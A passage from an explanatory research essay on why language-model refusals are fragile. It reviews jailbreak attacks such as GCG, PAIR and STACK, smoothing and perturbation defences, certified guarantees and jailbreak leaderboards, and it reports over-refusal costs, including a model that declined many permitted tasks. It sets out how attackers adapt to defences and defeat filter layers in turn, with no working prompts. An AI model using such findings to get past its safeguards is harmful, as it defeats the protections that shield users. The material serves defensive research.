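To calculate s, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. So s is the chance that the random edits change at least k characters of the string. Their Llama 2 prompts averaged 168 characters, about 96 of them in the attack string. If k is 5, replacing 5% of the prompt's characters breaks the attack in about half of the copies, and replacing 10% breaks it in about 99%.

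Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption and found no sharp threshold. (They also use the correct form of the formula for s, which has a wrong binomial coefficient in the SmoothLLM paper.) The success rate instead fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters, i. For GCG strings on Llama 2, their fitted curve is

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

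This gives 31% with no changes, 11% with three and 4% with six. Their replacement assumption is that the attack still works with probability at most ε once k characters change. They choose k and ε from measurements like these, so the certificate covers only attacks similar to the ones measured.

They explain the exponential by supposing that some characters in the string are critical and that the attack works only while all of them are intact. If each change hits a critical character with probability p, the attack survives i changes with probability (1 − p)^i, which is the formula for a conjunction under noise. The fitted curve puts p at about 31%. In a string of 100 characters, about 31 would then be critical, and replacing each character with probability 10% would leave all of them intact only 4% of the time.

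A fragile conjunction seems to describe optimised attacks better than it describes refusals. When Vega and colleagues randomly edited 5% of a prompt's characters, a flip rate of only 0.5–1% per edit would be enough to explain the refusals they broke. The same noise would break about 80% of attacks that depended on 31 critical characters.

But the exponential curve is an average over many attacks, and it could fall smoothly even if each attack had its own sharp threshold, so we can't conclude from it that each attack is a conjunction. The 1.3% that remains after many changes may also reflect the judge's mistakes, since Kumarappan and Mehrotra report that it depends partly on how the judge reacts to each model's responses.

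Rarity may also be enough to make an attack fragile. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that successful prompts are scattered thinly among failed ones, which is why attackers need many rounds of refinement and why a slight change to a successful prompt usually makes it fail. This resembles the Small-Set Expansion Theorem, under which any rule that rarely fires is fragile, whether or not it is a conjunction.

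### Attacks that survive the noise

Attacks that work through meaning survive typos better than attacks that depend on exact characters, as we would expect if that dependence makes attacks fragile. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG on Vicuna from 58% to 1%, but that of PAIR, which rewords the request, only from 82% to 47%. On GPT-4, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 50% to 25%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also report that PAIR's success rate falls more slowly as more characters change and levels off at a higher rate.

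A search doesn't always produce a fragile prompt either. Random search, another optimised attack, combines a searched string with a handwritten template. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM cut the rate from 90% to 0% on Llama 2, but only from 89% to 68% on Vicuna. The template may account for most of the attack's success on Vicuna, and a few typos wouldn't change its meaning.

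All of these attacks were designed without the defence in mind. Robey and colleagues also ran GCG against a differentiable approximation of SmoothLLM, and the resulting strings were no more successful than ordinary GCG strings. This is weak evidence of robustness, because randomness can stop a search from finding attacks that exist.

Chen and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. Under the attack that defeated most of the non-random defences they tested, models using SmoothLLM still refused 62–68% of harmful requests. They consider such figures far too optimistic. For example, they point out that 20 added tokens can change what a request means, so the true robustness of a smoothed detector of harmful prompts should be low.

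An attacker who knows about the noise can also favour prompts that don't depend on exact wording. When Lin and colleagues let PAIR refine its prompts against Vicuna with SmoothLLM in place, PAIR's success rate rose from 55% to 63%, close to the 69% it achieved with no defence.

### The cost to refusals

Noise affects the refusal as well as the attack. Suppose that a model refuses a request only if ten features are all present, and that noise independently removes each one with probability 0.1. The model would always refuse the original request, but it would refuse only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the noisy copies. A majority vote over 11 copies would then refuse about 15% of the time, and a vote over many more copies would almost always comply.

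With this much noise, the vote preserves a conjunction of up to six features but not a longer one. A conjunction of ten survives only if noise removes each feature less than 6.7% of the time. The vote preserves the six-of-ten rule at the original noise level, since 99.8% of noisy copies of a prompt with all ten features would still be refused.

The low flip rates under random typos suggest that voting over noisy copies would preserve the refusal for most plain harmful requests. If noise flips a refusal 1% of the time, the model will almost never comply with a majority of 11 copies. But flip rates differ greatly between requests, and if a refusal flips more than half the time, the vote would turn it into compliance.

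Smoothing can also make a model refuse less often, as one of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows. They replaced 25% of a prompt's tokens at random and had another model repair the text before passing it to the chat model. For GCG strings, this raised Vicuna's refusal rate from 0% to 98%. But for ICA, an attack that places examples of compliance before the request, it lowered Vicuna's refusal rate from 66% to 16%. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate under ICA also fell, from 86% to 73%, while Llama 2 7B refused every request with or without the noise.

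The ICA prompts contain an attack, so this doesn't measure what happens to plain harmful requests. The noise may have damaged the request more than the examples, or the repair may have made the request look harmless. Either way, noise can break the refusal before it breaks the attack, and which breaks first depends on both the attack and the model.

### The cost to useful answers

The noise also degrades answers to ordinary prompts. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 64.3% when Robey and colleagues replaced 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of the prompt. It fell only to 70.3% when they overwrote one continuous stretch of characters instead. The loss seems to be greater for free-form answers. On AlpacaEval, which scores answers to general instructions, Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced Vicuna's score from 61.5 to 27.8 and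 Qwen 2.5 7B's from 68.7 to 17.2.

Heavy noise can also distort the measured success of attacks. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters, the models often replied that the question was a meaningless string of words. Some judges count any reply without a stock refusal as a jailbreak, so adding noise sometimes appeared to make attacks more successful.

They tried to recover the lost usefulness by having the models answer the original prompt whenever the vote was safe. The models then followed ordinary instructions as well as they did without the defence. As described, though, under this rule the models would also answer the original attack prompt once noise had broken the attack in the copies. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that GCG succeeded at most 2% of the time against this version.

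Another option is to add the noise after the model has converted tokens into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. A small change to an embedding may preserve more of a word's meaning than a changed letter, which can turn it into another word. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) describes RESTA, a defence that makes ten copies of the prompt and adds random noise to the embeddings of the user's text in each. Each copy proposes the next token of the reply, and the most common proposal becomes the next token for all of them, so the defence doesn't need a judge. After 20 tokens, the model continues from the original prompt without noise. This relies on the first few tokens of a reply strongly influencing whether the rest is a refusal.

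In Lin and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, RESTA reduced PAIR's success rate to 30%, compared with 55% for SmoothLLM, and the AlpacaEval score fell only to 50.3.

### Searching for a refusal

Lin and colleagues' own detector searches for any disturbance that makes the model refuse, whereas SmoothLLM relies on how the model responds to most of the noisy copies. If the detector finds such a disturbance within a set number of tries, it blocks the prompt as a jailbreak. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt, so answers to harmless requests lose almost no quality.

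Repeated tries help the defender, just as they help an attacker who sends random edits. If a disturbance makes the model refuse a jailbreak prompt 5% of the time, 50 independent tries will produce at least one refusal, and so reveal the jailbreak, 92% of the time. But harmless prompts must very rarely trigger refusals, because even a rate of 0.1% per try would block about 5% of them over 50 tries.

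The detector mostly disturbs the embedding of the prompt's last token, which had more effect than disturbing harmful words. It first moves this embedding towards a few "anchor" tokens that worked in earlier searches, then tries random strengths. In Vicuna and Llama 2, 52% of the successful disturbances ended up nearest to the same token. The detector therefore works more like an attacker choosing a direction than like random noise.

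As the noise grew stronger, the model alternated between refusing and complying several times before its replies became gibberish. If noise only broke the attack's conditions one after another, the model should have refused more consistently as the noise increased.

The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna 13B in the same study, with AlpacaEval scores in the last row:

| Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA | Detector |
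|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 30% | 0% |
| Random search | 89% | 68% | 44% | 11% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75% | 52% | 44% | 26% |
| AlpacaEval score | 61.5 | 27.8 | 50.3 | 61.2 |

AutoDAN-Turbo, which develops its own attack strategies, was the hardest to detect. When it adapted to the detector, its success rate on Vicuna rose to 33%, while an adapted PAIR reached only 2%.

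The detector blocked at most 2% of harmless prompts, but those prompts were ordinary instructions. Harmless questions that look dangerous, such as who invented dynamite, are probably much closer to being refused. A detector that searches for any disturbance that triggers a refusal could block many of them.

### Guarantees against every small change

The certificates for SmoothLLM depend on assumptions about how attacks behave. Chen and colleagues prove guarantees that hold for every attack that replaces at most a given number of tokens, but these guarantees apply to a detector that labels prompts as harmful, not to the chat model's own refusals.

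Suppose noise masks each token with probability β, and let g be the share of noisy copies that the detector flags. If an attacker replaces d tokens, a noisy copy of the attack looks like a noisy copy of the original only when the noise masks all d of them, which has probability β^d. In the worst case, the detector misses every other copy, so

g(attack) ≥ g(original) − (1 − β^d).

If β = 0.1 and the detector flags every noisy copy of the original, this guarantees that it still flags at least 10% of copies after one token is replaced, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. A majority vote needs more than 50%, so it can't be certified against even one replaced token at this noise level.

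Chen and colleagues instead block a prompt if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000. With GPT-4o as the detector and random replacement rather than masking, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. Each certificate used a million noisy copies. When they raised the threshold to 10% or 50% in a set of representative configurations, the average fell to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover inserted or deleted tokens.

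A much larger guarantee may be impossible for such short requests, because changing a few tokens can remove their harmful meaning. The researchers judged by hand how many changes this would take for each request, and found that a correct detector could tolerate at most 2.12 replacements on average. The certified figure of 2.02 is close to this limit.

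## Whether the fragility is inherent

Changing a few tokens can make a harmful request harmless, so answering correctly requires some sensitivity to small changes. Fragility could be inherent in the strong sense that every function that correctly separates harmful from harmless requests has it. Or it could occur only in the functions that current training produces, in which case better training or safeguards outside the model could remove it.

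### When the right answer depends on a detail

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. Without "to shoot a crowd", this is an ordinary question about getting a gun. A model that refuses both versions or answers both is wrong about one of them. If a refusal function makes the same decision on both prompts in a fraction q of such pairs, it is wrong on at least q/2 of the prompts.

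Technical knowledge often has both harmful and legitimate uses. *FORTRESS* (2025), a test of national-security risks, notes that the abilities needed to develop a malicious chemical agent may also serve chemical protection or education. Sometimes the prompt doesn't show which use the person has in mind. If a chemist and a poisoner send identical prompts, the refusal function gives them identical answers, and one of those answers is wrong however the model is trained. An attacker can also defeat a policy that depends on stated intent by not stating it. For this reason, half of Timm and colleagues' 360 test requests are for information that should be harmful however the user frames the request.

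However, this kind of sensitivity doesn't explain most jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak gets an answer to the original harmful request, so a correct refusal function would refuse before and after the change to the prompt. Suppose a model refuses only when ten features are all present, and all ten are necessary for harm. Noise would often turn its refusals into compliance, but each time the new prompt would be harmless, so the attacker would gain nothing. Jailbreaks work because models are also sensitive to details that don't affect whether a request is harmful.

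### Impossibility results for safety training

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) argues that safety training can't prevent jailbreaks. It splits a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query affects only how likely each one is.

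The possible answers for a harmful concept include harmful ones, safe ones such as refusals, and a few irrelevant ones. With n possible answers, the model's output is a list of n probabilities that sum to 1, or a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The harmful zone contains every point where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least a threshold p. Safety training moves the output for ordinary wording out of this zone, and a jailbreak moves it back in. Su and colleagues find a lower limit on the chance that a jailbreak exists by bounding the volume of the points from which the attacker can't reach the zone. Researchers had already used this strategy to study adversarial examples in image classifiers.

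Su and colleagues assume that safety training leaves harmful answers possible. They cite experiments that extracted harmful answers to plain requests just by changing how the model samples its words. They also assume that the model doesn't give the same response to everything. A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak, so the result applies only to models that remain useful.

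How much this matters in practice depends on how much rewording the prompt can change the output. If no wording raised the total probability of harmful answers above one in a million, harmful answers would still be possible, but few attackers would see one. The result also applies only to the model itself. A perfect filter on the model's output would stop the whole system from returning harmful answers, so the assumption would no longer hold for that system.

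Su and colleagues also think the problem can be reduced. They changed the usual reinforcement learning objective to make safe answers more likely. Models trained this way resisted attacks better on two standard sets of harmful requests and did no worse on a test of general ability.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) makes a broader claim, that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. Prompts can be any length and needn't mean anything, so an attacker has infinitely many to choose from. But the paper notes that its proof doesn't show how to construct such a prompt, and that practical defences can still help. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the prompt is to find, which could take a billion years or only a few random typos.

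### Refusal-escape directions

The theory of refusal-escape directions looks for the weakness inside the network. It comes from Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one that certified smoothed detectors. They represent a prompt by its token embeddings, which an attacker can imagine changing by tiny amounts. Let g be the direction of change that most increases the model's tendency to answer, and let U be the set of directions that affect how harmful the model takes the request to be. The refusal-escape direction is

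g − (the part of g that lies in U).

If this is zero, a small change can affect the refusal only by altering the model's reading of harm. Otherwise, an attacker can push the model towards answering without changing that reading. A value of exactly zero would be a remarkable coincidence if U contains only a few directions, because even a 20-token prompt has more than 80,000 dimensions at 4,096 numbers per token.

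Chen and colleagues prove that the escape direction is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some come from the attention and feed-forward layers, which training can shape flexibly. Others come from normalisation, from the connections that carry activations past each layer, and from a mismatch at the end of the network between the directions for harm and for answering. The attention and feed-forward layers must cancel the other contributions on harmful prompts to eliminate the escape direction, while still producing useful answers to harmless prompts.

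According to their theorem, these two demands can conflict. The theorem relies on a property of analytic functions, which equal a power series near every point. If two analytic functions agree throughout any small region, they agree everywhere in the connected region where both are defined. Exact cancellation on harmful prompts therefore also fixes how the flexible layers behave on harmless ones. If good answers to harmless prompts require different behaviour, no setting of the parameters can satisfy both demands exactly.

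Approximate solutions may still exist. For example, the function 1/(1 + e^(−100x)) is analytic, so it can't be exactly 0 for every x below −1 and exactly 1 for every x above 1. But it is within 10⁻⁴³ of those values. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the escape directions below some threshold may be enough in practice, and that they haven't proved that every model faces the conflict. The theorem also requires harmful and harmless prompts to lie in one region where the network's computation has a fixed form. A network that uses ReLUs or routes different prompts through different components may not meet this condition.

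They also studied successful jailbreaks on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each jailbreak, they moved in a straight line from the embeddings of the refused prompt to those of the jailbreak. In many cases, the output already counted as a jailbreak within the first 5% of the path. Nearly all of the local shift towards answering lay along the escape direction. That last result is weaker than it looks, because the experiment used a single direction, fixed at the original prompt, as the model's representation of harm. In a space this large, almost any other direction is nearly perpendicular to it.

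If the theory is right, training that ties the harm and refusal directions together, as in *HARC*, should reduce the weakness even if it can't eliminate it.

### What written reasoning can change

A transformer has trouble learning parity in a single pass because of the sharp minimum, but it can write out intermediate results and solve the problem as a chain of easy steps. With bits coded as ±1, it starts from t₀ = 1 and computes

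tᵢ = xᵢ × tᵢ₋₁

for each bit in turn. Every step depends on just two values, however long the input is. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* proves that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded for any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a limited memory. In the paper's experiments, sharpness remained low even for inputs of about 300 bits.

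The drawback is the number of steps. If each step combines two values, a function that depends on all n inputs needs at least n − 1 steps, or 299 for 300 bits. A transformer can read many tokens at once, so this minimum doesn't apply to every function it computes. But Hahn and Rofin suspect that any parallel network of fixed depth will have trouble with highly sensitive functions unless the number of steps grows with the input.

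Written reasoning makes a sensitive function easier to learn but no less sensitive. Flipping one bit still reverses the parity, and an error in one step carries through to the end. If each step is wrong 1% of the time, the parity of 25 bits is wrong about 20% of the time.

Reasoning in steps probably makes refusals more accurate. A transformer can compute a long AND in one pass, but it may need several steps to work out whether a series of innocent-looking questions adds up to a dangerous request. It can also restate a disguised request in plain words, which makes the request easier to judge.

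Tests of deployed models only partly support the idea that reasoning protects against jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues say that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, because they give a model more opportunity to detect an adversarial prompt. Yet they ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest level available and found many attacks that worked on both. The two models that resisted every attack, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, started at a medium level, so the amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference.

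Older reasoning models could be very weak against jailbreaks. *aiXamine* (2026) scores resistance to attacks from 0 to 100. Against PAIR, DeepSeek-R1 scored 11 and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 5. Training a model to reason about safety policies doesn't guarantee consistency, as o3's answers to the firework question showed. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, which would require running the same attacks on one model at several reasoning levels.

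### Size, training and separate filters

Larger models are sometimes more robust, but not reliably. On the same PAIR test, a GPT model with 120 billion parameters scored 88 and one with 20 billion scored 72, while Qwen3.5 scored 98 with 122 billion parameters and 99 with 27 billion.

Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the recent progress to deliberate investment in safeguards. In a competition the institute helped run, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5, Davies says the institute's team needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. Robustness also varied within a single model, which took about five hours to break on requests related to biological weapons and about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

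This variation is strong evidence that the architecture does not set a fixed level of fragility. The same model can be easy or hard to break depending on where the developer has made an effort. Still, the team eventually broke every model it tested, and Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

One way to invest is to train on known attacks, as when past-tense examples taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. It is difficult to extend this protection to attacks that aren't in the training data. Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording. Improvement in one area also may not spread to others. For biological threats, experts found ten attacks that worked reliably on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In every other area, they found at least as many on Grok 4.5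 as on Grok 4.3.

Developers can also add separate filters that check the prompt, the model's reasoning, its activations or its reply. Any layer can block a request, so compliance now requires every layer to let it through. As with the six-of-ten rule, redundancy protects the refusal when one part fails.

If an attack gets past each of three layers of defense 10% of the time, and the layers fail independently, it gets past all three only 0.1% of the time. If the layers all fail on the same prompts, it still gets past all three 10% of the time. Timm and colleagues warn that disguised or indirect wording can often get past text filters, so two such filters may well fail on the same prompts. They recommend also monitoring activations, because these depend on how the model represents the text it is generating.

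An attacker may also be able to defeat the layers one by one. STACK, an attack that does this, succeeded in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios where conventional attacks had always failed. Filters also block some harmless requests. If each of three layers wrongly blocks 1% of them, together they block up to 3%.

### Four frontier systems in July 2026

Timm and colleagues ran their tests as part of a public ranking by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. They built attacks from 67 publicly known or in-house techniques, such as fictional framings, encodings and fixed follow-up messages. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the team tested 1,000 random combinations plus 500 chosen by an experienced attacker.

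The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each combination was first tried on eight requests per area, and the successful ones were tried on 24 others. Those that still worked were then tried on all 72 requests for that area, and counted as universal jailbreaks if they succeeded on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
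|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak for those two models.

A universal jailbreak, in which the same change works on most requests in an area, probably exploits a weakness that the refusals share rather than the particular features of each request. When Timm and colleagues checked the chemical and explosives requests, every model classified almost all of them as harmful and refused them when there was no jailbreak. Failure to detect harm therefore does not alone explain why the jailbreaks worked on the weaker models.

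Many attacks could still work despite a score of zero. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 300,000 combinations. The threshold for success, a measured rate of 75%, was also strict. In a sample checked by people, the automated judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks. If those error rates applied evenly, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the threshold. An attack that worked on half of all requests wouldn't count, though it would satisfy many attackers.

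The ranking also excludes attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Such attacks can reveal weaknesses that fixed ones miss. On *aiXamine*, GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 both scored about 99 against a fixed set of jailbreaks, but against PAIR, an adaptive attack, GPT-5 scored 75 and Grok 4.1 scored 38. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

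We can't infer from these results that the refusal functions inside Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are robust. The researchers tested hosted systems, whose developers usually add safeguards around the model, and their results don't distinguish the model's refusals from a filter's blocks. A system with a very fragile refusal function could get a perfect score if it had a good output filter. To measure the model's own refusals, the developer would have to switch off the other layers or record which layer stopped each attack.

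The results show that a deployed system can resist common attacks that work against its competitors. But the tests included only harmful requests, so they didn't measure how this resistance affects ordinary users, and a system that refused everything would also have ranked first.

### Ordinary instructions and long tasks

An attack that fails against a model under one set of instructions may succeed under another. Park, Kim and colleagues tested three attacks on seven older open models in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). They prepared each attack against a model with its default settings, then repeated the attack after adding one of five personality descriptions to the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions. None of the descriptions concerned safety, and the models always output their most likely next token.

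One description raised an attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%. Another attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. No description was consistently safe or dangerous. The one that added 56 percentage points to the first attack's success rate on Llama 2 added only four to another's and none to the third's.

In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality description made the attack more successful than it was by default. This is little evidence that the descriptions tend to weaken refusals, because we would expect about 17 or 18 such cases even if the default were no more resistant than the other five settings. It would then have a one-in-six chance of being the setting where the attack succeeds most often. The size of the changes is better evidence of fragility.

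Harmful requests without a jailbreak never succeeded under any description. This fits a refusal rule with a cutoff. A plain request may be so far above the cutoff that changing the personality makes no difference, while a jailbreak brings it close enough for the same change to decide the outcome. Park and colleagues also found that a model's position along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted whether an attack would work.

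Long tasks give an attacker more chances. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents that use tools such as files and databases, in interactions that averaged 14.7 turns. For every model, unsafe outcomes became more common with more turns. The share rose from 5% after one turn to 22% over the full interaction for GPT-4o, and from 0% to 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

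The increase doesn't by itself show that refusals wear down. If GPT-4o had an independent 5% chance of failing on every turn, 54% of 15-turn interactions would fail, far more than the observed 22%. Some interactions did begin with a refusal and end in an unsafe action, mostly with weaker models, but repeated tries can produce that pattern too. Some failures came from hidden instructions in files or from permission that had expired, rather than from a user wearing down a refusal.

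The attacker's ability to adapt had a clearer effect. GPT-4o's rate was 11% when the simulated attacker couldn't see the model's replies and 22% when it could. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 1% and 4%.

Asif and colleagues also gave the models matched versions of the tasks in which the requested action was allowed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 74% of these, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 95% and had unsafe outcomes in 2% of the adversarial versions. These preliminary results suggest that a model can be much more robust than most without refusing many legitimate requests. This is evidence against fragility being inherent in the strong sense, at least at the level seen in weaker models.
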